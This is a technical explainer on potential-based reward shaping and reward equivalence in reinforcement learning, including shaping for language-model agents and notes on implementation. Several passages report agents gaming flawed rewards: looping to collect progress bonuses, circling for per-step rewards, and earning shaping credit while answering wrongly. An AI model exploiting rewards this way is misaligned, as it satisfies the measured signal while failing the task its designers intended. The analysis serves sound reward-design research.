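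We can give the new average any other value L by setting the reward for risky to L/0.8 on reaching B and −L/0.8 on reaching C. Skalse and colleagues prove the general result as Theorem 4.2. For any reward R₁, any dynamics τ₁ and τ₂, and any function L(s,a), some S'-redistribution of R₁ under τ₁ has an average of L(s,a) under τ₂ for every state and action where the two dynamics differ.

For each such pair (s,a), the proof solves two linear equations for the new rewards of each next state. Their average under τ₁ must equal the old average, and their average under τ₂ must equal L(s,a). The equations could conflict only if the next-state probabilities under τ₁ were a multiple of those under τ₂. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so they would then have to be identical, and the theorem covers only pairs where they differ.

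Skalse and colleagues apply this to a reward learned in one environment, such as a simulator, and used in another, such as the real world. If the learning data depend only on Q-values, or on something computed from them such as the optimal policy, the data are the same for R₁ and all its redistributions. The true reward and a learned one may then agree perfectly in training but have nothing in common wherever the dynamics have changed.

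The data allow such an extreme reward, but a learning algorithm won't necessarily pick it. A small change in the dynamics also does little harm unless the rewards are very large. If the probability of reaching C fell only from 0.5 to 0.49, the rewards would have to be 400 and −400 to average 8. Limiting the size of rewards therefore limits the harm, though the theorem assumes no such limit.

The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the next state. Among rewards of the form R(s,a), redistribution can't change anything, and the average reward for an action is the same under all dynamics. This constant average is correct when the true reward has this form, but it makes the stored shaping reward wrong. The stored reward's average for risky stays at 2.5 when the correct average has dropped to 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 7 = −1.1.

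### Adding one token at a time

A language model writes text in units called tokens. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes this as a decision problem in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the current state with that token added to the end. The reward has the form r(s,a) and is zero until the model produces the token that ends its response.

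Here a state-action reward can include the shaping term for any potential on text. With no discounting, the bonus for adding token a to text s is Φ(s followed by a) − Φ(s), which depends only on s and a. Unlike the stored bonus for risky, this bonus stays correct in use, because adding a token has the same result as it did in training.

*Length Value Model* (2026) applies this to response length, proposing a learned model of length as the potential so that the agent gets feedback at every token. A direct reward for short responses would change which response is best. But according to the paper, shaping leaves the objective unchanged if the shaping term and the return use the same discount and the potential stays fixed during training.

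Software can check the text without affecting the next state. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, train a model to write proofs that the program Lean can verify. Each action is one step of the proof, called a tactic, and the next state is the old proof with the tactic added. Lean's output affects the reward but isn't added to the text, so s and a still determine the next state.

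Their reward is nevertheless not a shaping term. Every tactic in a successful proof scores 1. In a failed proof, each tactic before the first error scores −0.05, and the rest score −0.1. The same tactic after the same text can therefore score 1 or −0.05, depending on what the model writes later. Kim and Yun point out that the scores along any one proof can be written as differences of a potential, but two proofs of the same theorem may need different potentials for the same text. Suppose both have three steps, and one of them succeeds while the other fails at the last step. If the potential is zero at the end of both, it must start at −3 for the successful proof and 0.2 for the failed one.

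Kim and Yun therefore use shaping as a way to think about their scores and don't claim any guarantee about optimal policies. The scores seem to help. With 64 attempts per problem, a model trained with them solved 59.2% of the MiniF2F benchmark, compared with 57.9% for one trained on final outcomes alone.

### When a tool or a user replies

An agent that uses tools has less control over its next state. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, model each exchange in two steps. The language model chooses an action based on the history, and the environment then draws a reply from a probability distribution that depends on the history and the action. The next state includes the reply, so two identical searches can lead to different states by returning different pages, just as the risky action can lead to B or C.

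If the designer knows the distribution of replies, expected shaping works here too. Wu and colleagues built a test task in which an agent has to identify a hidden target with unreliable tools, and the prompt lists how likely each tool is to give each reply. Suppose a simpler version has two equally likely targets and one tool, which answers "yes" 90% of the time for the first target and 30% for the second. The potential is the probability that the agent's best guess is right, and we ignore discounting and any penalty for using the tool.

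The potential starts at 0.5. A "yes" reply from the tool raises it to 0.75, and a "no" raises it to 0.875. The reply is "yes" 60% of the time, so the expected shaping for using the tool is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.3. A state-action reward can give this 0.3 for using the tool, while a transition reward gives 0.25 after a "yes" or 0.375 after a "no".

Nobody has such a table for a web search engine, let alone a human user. Even a good estimate would go out of date when the search index changed. The practical solution is to wait for the reply and compute the shaping term from its actual text.

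*TIPS* (Xie, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. The potential is the log-probability that a frozen copy of the agent, called the "teacher", assigns to the correct answer given the text so far. After each search, the agent gets a reward proportional to the change in this potential. *TIPS* attaches the reward to the last step of the turn, and the state after that step includes the retrieved pages.

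This is ordinary shaping at the level of tokens. Every piece of text has the potential of the last completed turn, so the potential changes only when a turn ends.

The agent chooses only the query, so a reward that has to be set before the search results arrive can't include their effect on the potential. The main text of the paper also describes a whole turn, including the results, as a single action. The shaping term would appear to fit R(s,a) under that description, because the state and action would determine the next state, but the action would then include results the agent doesn't choose.

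A 7-billion-parameter model trained with the method averaged 41.7% exactly correct answers across seven benchmarks, compared with 37.3% when trained with PPO, a standard algorithm, using only a reward for the final answer. Shaping worked less well when the potential came from either of two other teachers, even though both answered questions at least as well as the agent. Xie and colleagues attribute this to those teachers behaving less like the agent.

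### Which methods keep the optimal policy

Wu and colleagues give a general test for rewards on intermediate steps. Maximising such a reward is guaranteed to maximise the final outcome if and only if, at every history, each action that is best for the step rewards is also best for the outcome. Shaping passes this test and keeps the whole set of best actions if the potential is a function of the history just before each action (including the latest reply), if the discounts match, and if the final potential is zero.

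The condition on the final potential is easy to miss when there is no discounting. The shaping terms then add up to the final potential minus the initial one, with no discount factor to shrink the final potential. Xie and colleagues set the final potential to zero and correctly conclude that the optimal policy stays the same. They also say that subtracting a constant from Φ can always make the final potential zero, which is wrong. If one conversation ends with a log-probability of −0.1 and another with −3, subtracting the same constant from both can't make both zero. The designer has to set the potential of each finished conversation to zero directly.

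A variant in the same paper fails for this reason, although Xie and colleagues say that it also preserves the optimal policy. It rewards a turn only if the teacher's confidence in the correct answer reaches a new high, so the rewards add up to the highest confidence reached minus the starting level. The highest confidence depends on which pages the agent found, so an agent can earn these rewards by finding the right page and then giving a wrong answer.

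*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) has the same problem in text without tools. Its potential is a score for the quality of the reasoning so far, which is zero for the question alone. The paper adds up the differences in potential and gets the score of the complete response, so it doesn't need to score any intermediate text. It also states a theorem that the optimal policy doesn't change. The cancellation argument doesn't support this, because the final score remains in the total reward. If two responses are equally correct and one has a higher reasoning score, adding the score gives that one a higher total reward.

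Papers also differ on whether the potential may change during training. *Length Value Model* warns that the usual guarantee no longer applies directly if the potential and the agent are updated together. Xie and colleagues refresh their teacher from time to time and argue that this is harmless. They are right if each conversation uses one teacher throughout, because the shaping terms then cancel. If the teacher changed mid-conversation, the agent would gain the old potential on reaching a state and lose the new one on leaving it, and the difference would remain in the return. Xie and colleagues do report small shifts in the returns after each refresh, until the agent's value estimates adjust.

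*HarnessMDP* (2026) studies how to control a harness, the program that runs a language model as an agent. The language model is part of the environment, so the controller's action doesn't determine what text comes next. The paper uses a shaped reward that depends on s, a and s', sets the final potential to zero, and proves that shaping shifts the expected return of every policy by the same constant. But its experiments set all potentials to zero, so they don't test whether shaping helps.

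Other methods use a difference of potentials without claiming to preserve the optimal policy. *PGPO* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) runs several attempts at the same task and sets each observation's potential to the average return that follows it. An action gets credit if it leads to an observation with a higher potential, even if that attempt later fails. In one household task, opening the right cabinet gets more credit than walking to a cabinet the agent has already reached.

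The method compares this difference with those of other actions taken after the same observation, and uses the result directly to make the action more or less likely. It never adds up the differences over later steps, so they don't cancel, and Zheng and colleagues say they don't claim the guarantee. Their method is justified instead by what the difference would measure if the potential were the agent's true value function and the discounts matched. An action's average difference would then be its advantage, which is how much better the action is than the agent's usual behaviour in that state.

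Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026), in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, train agents to use websites. The state is the list of past actions plus the current page, and the next page also depends on server data that the agent can't see. The basic reward is 1 if the next state meets the goal, so it depends on the next state before any shaping. They give the standard shaping formula but use rewards for reaching milestones, and accept that these may change the optimal policy. Training raised the success rate of Gemma 3, an open 12-billion-parameter model, from 6.4% to 43.0% on the WebArena-Lite benchmark. This is good evidence that the method helps agents learn, but we can't tell from it whether the milestone rewards left the optimal policy unchanged.

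## Adding a shaping term in training code

A training program can compute the exact shaping term without knowing the dynamics, because it has the next state as soon as the environment responds to an action. In the Gymnasium library, a function called `step` handles each action. According to Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, it draws the next state and returns an observation of that state along with the reward R(s,a,s'). The shaping code goes between this function and the learner:

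1. At the start of an episode, save the starting state as s.
2. Let the agent choose an action and pass it to the environment.
3. Receive the next state s' and the reward, and check whether s' is terminal.
4. Look up Φ(s'), or use 0 if s' is terminal.
5. Add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward and give the result to the learner.
6. Save s' as the new s and go back to step 2, unless the episode has ended.

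In the running example, if the agent chooses risky and lands in C, the learner receives 7 and then −4, the shaped rewards from the earlier table.

The γ in step 5 must be the discount rate that the learner uses in its own updates (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012, *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*). If you leave it out and add only the change in potential, Φ(s') − Φ(s), the learner still discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, arriving in a state adds Φ, but leaving it one step later subtracts only 0.9Φ, so the agent keeps a tenth of the potential.

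Leaving out the discount can change the best action. In the running example, swapping the potentials of B and C gives B 10 and C 0. Safe always leads through B, which adds 1 to its value. Risky leads through B half the time, which adds 0.5 on average. Safe is then worth 3.1 and risky 3.0, so the agent picks the wrong action. With the discount, the values are 2.1 and 2.5, as they were before the swap.

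### Terminal states

The episode stops when the agent enters a terminal state, so no later step subtracts that state's potential. Grześ (2017) points out in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that the return of an N-step episode therefore keeps the last term of the telescoping sum, γᴺΦ(s_N), and that the agent's actions affect where the episode ends.

In Grześ's example, an agent in a state with a potential of 0 can move to either of two terminal states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. The other gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With γ = 0.9, the shaped rewards are 100 + 9 = 109 and 0 + 900 = 900, so the agent prefers the one with no reward. This happens for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1.

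On the final step, the code has to set the terminal state's potential to zero and still add the shaping term, which is then −Φ(s) for the preceding state s. Grześ had earlier suggested leaving out the shaping reward on this step, but that doesn't solve the problem because nothing then subtracts Φ(s).

A nonzero potential at the end of an episode can also do harm when there is only one terminal state. If the goal has a potential of 5, it adds 5γᴺ to the return of an N-step episode, which favours short routes more than the original reward does.

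A learned potential won't be zero at terminal states, so the code has to set it to zero there. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (Müller and Kudenko, 2026) does this for robot tasks. A vision language model compares pairs of camera images and picks the one closer to the goal, and a network learns a score from these choices. The potential is the rescaled score in non-terminal states and 0 in terminal ones.

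### Time limits

Training programs also stop episodes when time runs out. Towers and colleagues call this truncation and distinguish it from termination, which depends on the state reached. In their example, an agent races a fixed number of laps. If the finish is a terminal state, the agent can cross the line at a speed that would make it crash a moment later, but if it is only a cutoff, the agent should drive as though the race continued.

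After a terminal state, the learner counts all future reward as zero. After a cutoff, it should bootstrap, which means using its own estimate of the last state's value. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) found that, in a grid world with two goals, an agent that didn't bootstrap at the cutoff failed to learn the policy that is best without a time limit.

Papers disagree about what the potential should be when an episode is cut off. Grześ sets it to zero wherever an episode stops. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) does the same and explicitly includes time limits. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) keeps the usual potential and bootstraps.

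When an episode is cut off before it ends, the right shaping term for the last step depends on whether the learner bootstraps. A learner that bootstraps uses the shaped value of the last state, V(s') − Φ(s'), so the shaping term must include γΦ(s') to cancel the subtracted potential. A learner that treats the cutoff as the end of the episode doesn't use this value, so the shaping term must set the potential of s' to zero.

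The running example shows this if we stop each episode after one step, when the agent is in B or C, and assume the learner's estimates are correct. Each cell gives the values of safe and risky.

| Potential at the cutoff | Learner bootstraps | Learner treats the cutoff as the end |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 2.1, 2.5 | −1.5, 2.5 |
| Zero | 2.1, −2.0 | −1.5, −2.0 |
| Correct shaped values | 2.1, 2.5 | −1.5, −2.0 |

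Both mismatches reverse the choice. The effect is smaller when the cutoff comes later. Khabibullaev and Dandekar stop episodes after 324 steps with γ = 0.99, so a potential left over at the end changes the return measured from the first step by at most about 4% of the largest potential.

### When the reward function receives only the current state

If a training framework passes only the current state to the designer's reward function, the function can't compute the shaping term, which also depends on the next state. The designer might instead add Φ(s) as a bonus in each state.

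Suppose an agent is in a state next to a goal worth 1, with a bonus of 0.2 and γ = 0.9. If it finishes, it gets 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. If it stays there forever, it gets 0.2 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.2/(1 − 0.9) = 2.0. Staying is worth more, so the agent never finishes.

With the shaping term, finishing gives a reward of 1 + 0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Each step of waiting gives 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 = −0.02, so waiting forever gives a discounted total of −0.2.

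| Reward | Finish | Wait forever | Advantage of finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Goal plus Φ(s) | 1.2 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
| Goal plus shaping term | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1 |

Even a small bonus makes waiting more rewarding than finishing if it is above (1 − γ)/γ times the goal reward. That threshold is 11% of the goal reward at γ = 0.9 but only about 1% at γ = 0.99, a common setting.

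Language models can make a similar mistake when they write reward functions. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In one task, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One generated function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and solved the task only about 5% of the time. At their discount rate of 0.99, stepping forward forever would give a total discounted reward of 0.02/(1 − 0.99) = 2.

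The generated functions could have avoided this mistake with the same signature. They receive the whole transition and can store values between steps, so one could have saved the previous potential and computed the shaping term. But the method doesn't require rewards to be potential-based, and Wang and colleagues say that their rewards come with no guarantee.

Rewards without the guarantee can still help. On the same task, agents succeeded 2.3% of the time without shaping and 58.3% with functions the language model wrote in one attempt. Success rose to 97.6% when the model was warned about common failures and could revise its functions after short training runs. In a different grid world, though, functions written in one attempt lowered success from 64.4% to 38.2%.

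### Putting the potential into the starting values

If the reward function can't change, the designer can put the potential into the learner's starting values instead. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of estimated Q-values and updates one entry after each step:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)]

The maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. The learning rate α determines how far the entry moves.

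*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011; first published in 2003) compares a learner that receives the shaping term with one that receives only the original reward but starts with Φ(s) added to each of its Q-values for s. Wiewiora proves that if both learners have the same experiences, they make the same changes to their Q-tables.

In the running example, let α be 0.5 and suppose the agent takes the risky action and lands in C. The shaped learner starts with zeros everywhere. Its error, the quantity in brackets, is 7 + 0 − 0 = 7, so its value for risky rises by 3.5, from 0 to 3.5. The unshaped learner starts with 2 for both actions in A and 10 in C. Its error is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7, so its value for risky also rises by 3.5, from 2 to 5.5. The unshaped learner's values in A are still higher by Φ(A) = 2 for both actions.

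Adding Φ(s) to the initial Q-values works whichever arguments the reward function takes, because the Q-learning update already uses the next state. The added values contribute γΦ(s') through the maximum over next-state Q-values and −Φ(s) through the subtracted Q(s, a), which sum to the shaping term.

The equivalence has limits:

- The two learners behave alike only if they choose actions by comparing Q-values within a state. Wiewiora notes that most common rules do so, including always taking the best action or occasionally taking a random one. A rule that depends on the absolute size of a Q-value can treat the two tables differently.
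- The proof is for Q-learning with a table. Wiewiora says that it extends to related methods that update values from one step to the next, but Bahrpeyma warns against assuming that it holds for neural networks.
- A method that learns directly from returns, without estimating values, has no starting values to set.
- The potential must stay fixed during training.

A designer can often avoid the difficulty with neural networks by adding Φ(s) to the network's output and using the sum as the Q-value. The learner's errors then match those of a shaped learner that uses the output alone. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out the same relation for algorithms that learn a state value alongside a policy. The relation holds only if potentials are zero at terminal states, the learner bootstraps at time limits, and the software doesn't rescale rewards during training.

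### Storing the previous state

Another option is to store the previous state as part of the current one, as in the enlarged problem described earlier. A reward function that receives only the enlarged state (s_prev, s) can then pay

Φ(s) − Φ(s_prev)/γ.

This is the shaping term for the step from s_prev to s, divided by γ to offset the extra discount on a reward that arrives one step late. For the step from A to C, it gives the 7.8 calculated earlier. The first state of an episode has no previous state, so the function returns 0 there.

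Because of the delay, the shaping term for the last step of an episode should be added in the terminal state, but most programs stop there and never add it. With the swapped potentials, the shaping term for leaving B should be −10, so omitting it makes the return through B too high by 0.9 × 10 = 9. Safe then appears to be worth 11.1 and risky 7.0, although risky is better. The program has to either run one more step to add the term or include it in the reward for the last real step.

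The enlarged state has room for any potential on the original states, but not for every potential on the enlarged states. Suppose the designer wants a potential Ψ(s_prev, s) that depends on which way the agent is moving. When the agent goes on to s', the shaping term is

γΨ(s,s') − Ψ(s_prev,s).

This term depends on s', which the current enlarged state doesn't include. We could store two previous states and add this term to a later reward, but then a potential that depends on all three states wouldn't work. However many states we store, the enlarged problem is still a decision problem whose reward depends only on its current state, so the potential must still be equal on all the enlarged states that can come next.

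### Potentials that depend on time

A designer may want to change the potential during training, for example when a learned estimate improves. Devlin and Kudenko write this potential as Φ(s,t), where t is the time at which the agent arrived in s. If it arrives in s' at time t', the shaping term is

γΦ(s',t') − Φ(s,t).

If the potential changes over time, the shaping reward depends on the times as well as the two states. The terms still cancel, because the amount subtracted on leaving a state is the potential that the state had on arrival. The return changes by −Φ(s₀,t₀), which doesn't depend on what the agent does. The guarantee holds even if the potential never converges, as Devlin and Kudenko demonstrate with random potentials.

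The safest implementation saves the value of Φ(s',t') on arrival and subtracts that saved value on the next step. Suppose the potential of C drops from 10 to 6 while the agent is there. Arriving in C added 0.9 × 10 = 9. If the code looks up the potential again, leaving C subtracts only 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, and the agent keeps 3.6. Saving the value also solves the previous section's problem of a teacher that changes mid-conversation.

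Starting values can't replace a changing potential because the designer sets them once, before training, and they can't reflect later changes. Devlin and Kudenko show that a learner with a changing potential and one with only starting values can choose different actions after the same experiences, although both can still converge to an optimal policy.

Many algorithms also store past steps in a replay buffer and learn from them repeatedly. If the code updates the potential of s' in a stored step but keeps the old potential of s, the terms no longer cancel. Bahrpeyma explains that recomputing both with the current potential gives an ordinary shaping term, but the learner's target then moves each time the potential changes. Müller and Kudenko's 2026 method recomputes the shaping rewards in the buffer after each update of the potential. To allow this, the buffer has to store s, s' and the unshaped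 reward, or enough information to recover them.

### Potentials that depend on the action

Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extend shaping to potentials of the form Φ(s,a), which let a designer recommend particular actions. One version, look-ahead advice, adds

γΦ(s',a') − Φ(s,a).

Here a' is the action the agent takes after reaching s'. Even a transition reward R(s,a,s') does not take a' as an argument, so the code can compute the term only after the agent chooses a'.

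The shaping terms cancel except for −Φ(s,a), which depends on the action. Suppose the designer recommends the risky action in state A by giving it a potential of 1, and sets all other potentials to zero. The shaped value of risky is then 4.5 − 1 = 3.5, while safe stays at 4.1. An agent that compares these values would choose safe, against the designer's advice. It has to add Φ(s,a) back to each shaped value when it chooses an action, which restores the value of risky to 4.5.

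Look-back advice uses the previous state and action instead:

Φ(s,a) − Φ(s_prev,a_prev)/γ

From any step onwards, these terms cancel, leaving −Φ(s_prev,a_prev)/γ. The agent has already made that earlier choice, so this amount is the same for every action it can take now. *RUDDER* (2018) points out that the reward then depends on the previous step as well as the current one. An ordinary transition reward can't depend on the previous step unless the designer stores the previous state and action in the current state.

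### Learning speed

Even a perfect potential doesn't guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) used the optimal value function as the potential in a 25-by-25 grid. An agent whose Q-values all started at 0 learned quickly, but agents whose Q-values started at 1 or −1 hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps.

If the Q-values start well above 0, every action at first does worse than its Q-value predicted, because even the best one earns a shaped reward of only 0. The agent therefore has to try them all. If the Q-values start well below 0, even a bad action can look better than the ones the agent hasn't tried, and the agent may keep choosing it.

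Khabibullaev and Dandekar compared potentials in 160 PPO training runs. In one task, the agent has to cross a line of lava through a single gap, and stepping into the lava ends the episode. The agent could see only the 7 by 7 block of squares around it, but the potentials used the full map. One potential was based on the straight-line distance to the goal and another on the length of the shortest safe path. A third group of agents got a bonus for reducing the straight-line distance but no penalty for increasing it, so this bonus wasn't potential-based. Each row of the table summarises ten runs.

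| Added reward | Average success during training | Final success | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 45% | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 84% | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |
| Bonus for progress only | 0% | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |

The shortest-path potential led agents to the gap. Its advantage over no shaping was barely statistically significant here (p = 0.0499), but clearer when the agent saw only 5 by 5 squares (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference to average success. The agents with the progress-only bonus moved in loops and collected it repeatedly.

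The extra deaths occur because the potentials are negative before the episode ends and zero at terminal states. Both potentials are −1 at the start and rise towards 0 at the goal. Halfway there, the straight-line potential is −0.5, so stepping into lava earns a shaping reward of 0.5, while the best step towards the goal earns only about 0.12. The total discounted shaping is the same whether an episode ends in lava or at the goal, so dying is never the best policy. But an agent that has just started learning doesn't yet have accurate estimates of later rewards.

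The shortest-path potential could also make learning worse. In a task where the agent had a view of 5 by 5 squares and faced a wall instead of lava, average success was 94% without shaping and 65% with it. Three of the ten shaped runs never learned. With so few runs, the difference in averages wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.22).

One possible cause of the failures was that a negative potential gives the agent a small reward for standing still. If Φ is −1 and γ is 0.99, staying put earns −0.99 + 1 = 0.01 per step. Khabibullaev and Dandekar added 1 to the potential of every nonterminal state, which turned this reward into a penalty. Two of ten runs still never learned, so that reward alone doesn't explain the failures. The shift also made the step into the goal less rewarding, because the agent lost a positive potential on arrival.

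Müller and Kudenko's 2026 method limits this last effect by keeping every potential below 0.9 when the goal reward is 1. The step into the goal then always gives a reward above 0.1, even the first time the agent succeeds.

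## Working out which rewards are equivalent under each signature

Two reward functions can differ and still rank an agent's policies in the same order, as the original and shaped rewards in the running example do. Anyone who compares two rewards, or learns one from data, needs to know which differences affect the ranking, and that depends on whether the environment might change.

### Equivalent for all dynamics

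Gleave and colleagues give the usual definition of equivalence for dynamics that are unknown or may change, and Wulfe and colleagues also use it. A bounded reward R_B is equivalent to R_A if, for some positive number λ and some bounded potential Φ, it equals λR_A plus the shaping term from Φ on every transition, including those that are currently impossible. The relation works in both directions, because dividing by λ and using the potential −Φ/λ turns R_B back into R_A. Combining two such changes also gives a change of the same kind, so rewards fall into separate classes. All the rewards in a class rank policies alike whatever the dynamics and starting states.

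The discount rate does have to stay the same. Suppose it drops from 0.9 to 0.4 in the running example. Under the original reward, safe becomes the better action, at 0.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.1 compared with 0.4 × 5 = 2 for risky. Under the shaped reward, which the designer calculated with 0.9, risky is still better, at 2.5 compared with −1.5 + 0.4 × 4 = 0.1 for safe. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that any change in the discount rate, however small, can cause such a reversal if the potential is large enough.

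### Equivalent in one environment

A designer who knows the dynamics and expects them to stay the same can use a weaker requirement, under which two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies the same way under those dynamics. This also permits S'-redistribution, which changes the rewards for particular next states without changing the expected reward of any action in any state.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the difference with a slippery grid whose edges wrap around. An agent that chooses "right" moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. Suppose one reward gives 1 for any move one column to the right and −1 for any move one column to the left. A second reward gives −1 for a move straight to the right and 2 for each diagonal move to the right, with the signs reversed for moves to the left. Both rewards average 1 for choosing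 right, −1 for choosing left and 0 for choosing up or down, so they are equivalent in this environment. If the agent stops slipping, going right is best under the first reward and going left is best under the second.

Two rewards order policies the same way in an environment if and only if they differ by shaping, positive scaling and S'-redistribution. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved this theorem in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and the version here follows the restatement by Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) in *STARC*.

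The theorem assumes that the sets of states and actions are finite, the discount rate is below 1, and the agent can reach every state. Rewards in an unreachable state never affect a return, so without the last assumption many other changes would be harmless too. *STARC* points out that we can delete unreachable states.

We know that the three changes preserve the ordering, and adding a third action to state A of the running example helps show why no others do. The new action, "quit", leads straight to T and gives a reward of 3. Risky is still worth 4.5 and safe 4.1. A policy that chooses risky with probability 11/15 and quits otherwise is worth 3 + 11/15 × 1.5 = 4.1, so it ties with safe. Any reward with the same ordering must preserve this tie, so the value of safe must still be 11/15 of the way from the value of quit to the value of risky.

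The same reasoning works in any environment. Every policy ties with some mixture of the worst policy and the best one, and two rewards with the same ordering must agree on the proportions. (The agent could choose between the two at the start, but some ordinary policy takes each action in each state equally often, after discounting.) The expected returns under the two rewards are then related by

J₁ = λJ₂ + b

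for some positive λ and some constant b.

Let F = R₁ − λR₂. Every policy has the same expected return under F, so every policy is optimal and all actions in a state s have the same value V(s). By the Bellman equation, the average of F over next states is V(s) − γ Σ τ(s'|s,a)V(s'), which is the expected value of the shaping term for the potential Φ = −V. So R₁ is λR₂ plus a shaping term, apart from an S'-redistribution.

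*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a related question without assuming finite sets. It proves that if an agent earns a bonus for acting randomly, its behaviour in one environment determines its reward only up to shaping and changes that don't affect that behaviour.

### When only the optimal policies matter

Two rewards can have the same optimal policies but rank the other policies differently. Suppose the reward for quitting rises from 3 to 3.5. Risky is still the best action and safe is still second. But the value of a policy that chooses risky with probability 0.7 and quits otherwise rises from 4.05, which is less than the value of safe, to 4.2, which is more.

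Skalse and colleagues describe all the reward changes that leave the set of optimal policies the same in one environment. A change can give each state any new value, as long as the new rewards, averaged over next states, make each optimal action achieve exactly that value and every other action fall short of it by any amount. Scaling, shaping and redistribution are special cases.

Requiring only the same optimal policies gives far fewer classes than requiring the same ordering of policies. With three states and two actions, in each state either the first action is better, the second is better, or they tie. That makes 3³ = 27 classes, while the number of policy orderings is infinite. In the running example without quit, the two relations are the same, because policies differ only in their probability of taking the risky action. A higher probability can be better, worse or neither, and each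 of these three orderings has a different set of optimal policies.

Skalse and colleagues point out that the full ordering of policies matters when training may stop before it reaches an optimal policy. Two rewards with the same optimum could still rank imperfect policies differently.

Jenner and colleagues prove that a bonus that preserves the optimal policies for every original reward also preserves the whole ordering of policies. As in their proof for partly known dynamics, every policy must be optimal when the bonus is the only reward. The bonus therefore adds the same amount to every policy's expected return, whatever the original reward is.

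### The same ordering under every τ

Two reward functions can order policies the same way under all dynamics without being equivalent by Gleave and colleagues' definition. Skalse and Abate give an example with two states, x and y, each with two actions. Every reward is zero except for the first action in x. One reward function gives 1 if that action leads back to x and 0.5 if it leads to y. The other gives 0.5 and 1, respectively.

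Under any dynamics, the average reward for this action is between 0.5 and 1 with either function, so both functions rank policies by how often the agent takes that action, with later times counting less. But no combination of scaling and shaping can turn one function into the other. Both functions give zero reward on all of the second action's transitions, so the shaping term must be zero on those transitions, which is possible only if Φ is zero everywhere. The scaling factor λ would then have to be both 0.5 and 2.

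This is consistent with the converse that Ng and colleagues proved. They showed that a bonus that is not a shaping term does harm for some original reward, but that need not be the fixed reward used here.

The two reward functions do rank some individual trajectories differently. Suppose the agent takes the first action in x once and then only the second action. The first function gives a higher return if the agent stays in x on the first step, and the second function gives a higher return if it moves to y. The agent can't choose between these trajectories in any environment, because its policy selects the action but not the outcome.

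Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards are equivalent under Gleave and colleagues' definition exactly when they agree on all lotteries over trajectories with the same starting state. The definition is therefore slightly stricter than necessary for ranking policies.

Amin and Singh (2016) prove in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards on states have the same optimal policies in every environment exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. The environments can differ in their action sets, discount rates and dynamics.

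### Which signatures appear in a class when the dynamics may change

From here on, "equivalent for all dynamics" means equivalent by Gleave and colleagues' definition. If two state-action rewards R_A and R_B are equivalent in this sense, then R_B − λR_A is a shaping term that depends only on s and a, so it must be constant, as we saw earlier.

Each class therefore contains at most one state-action reward, apart from scaling and adding a constant. If there is a terminal state, the constant has to be zero. In the running example, the only state-action rewards equivalent to the original are its positive multiples.

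Many classes contain no state-action reward. A class contains one only if its members have the form g(s,a) + h(s'). The reward for the can-collecting robot doesn't have this form, so no state-action reward stays equivalent to it when the dynamics change.

Although shaping can't turn one state-action reward into a substantially different one, it can turn a reward with one restricted signature into a reward with another. Take any reward R(s) and use it as its own potential:

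R(s) + γR(s') − R(s) = γR(s')

So a reward for being in a state is equivalent to a discounted reward for entering it. The return changes only by R(s₀), which the agent no longer receives for its starting state. Since scaling is allowed, R(s') without the discount factor is equivalent too. Some papers give R(s) when the agent leaves s, while Amin and Singh give it on arrival, but both conventions rank policies the same way in a task without terminal states.

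Terminal states need more care, because an agent can earn a reward for entering one but not for being in one. In the maze task, the agent gets −1 for every step until it escapes. Let γ = 0.9, and let the potential be −10 at every position in the maze and 0 at the exit. The shaping reward for an ordinary step is then −9 + 10 = 1, which cancels the penalty. For the last step it is 0 + 10 = 10, so the total reward for that step is 9. A reward of −1 for every step, which depends only on the state the agent leaves, is therefore equivalent to a reward of 9 for escaping and 0 before that, which depends only on the state the agent enters.

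If an equivalence class contains a reward R(s), every state-action reward in that class equals R(s) up to scaling and an added constant. A reward that depends on the action therefore can't be equivalent to any R(s), nor to any R(s'). In the running example, the safe action gets an extra 0.5, so neither signature can express an equivalent reward.

### Which signatures appear in a class when the environment is fixed

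In a single environment, every class contains a state-action reward. Averaging any transition reward in the class over next states gives one. A designer who is sure the dynamics won't change can therefore use a reward R(s,a) to represent any ordering of policies that a transition reward could produce.

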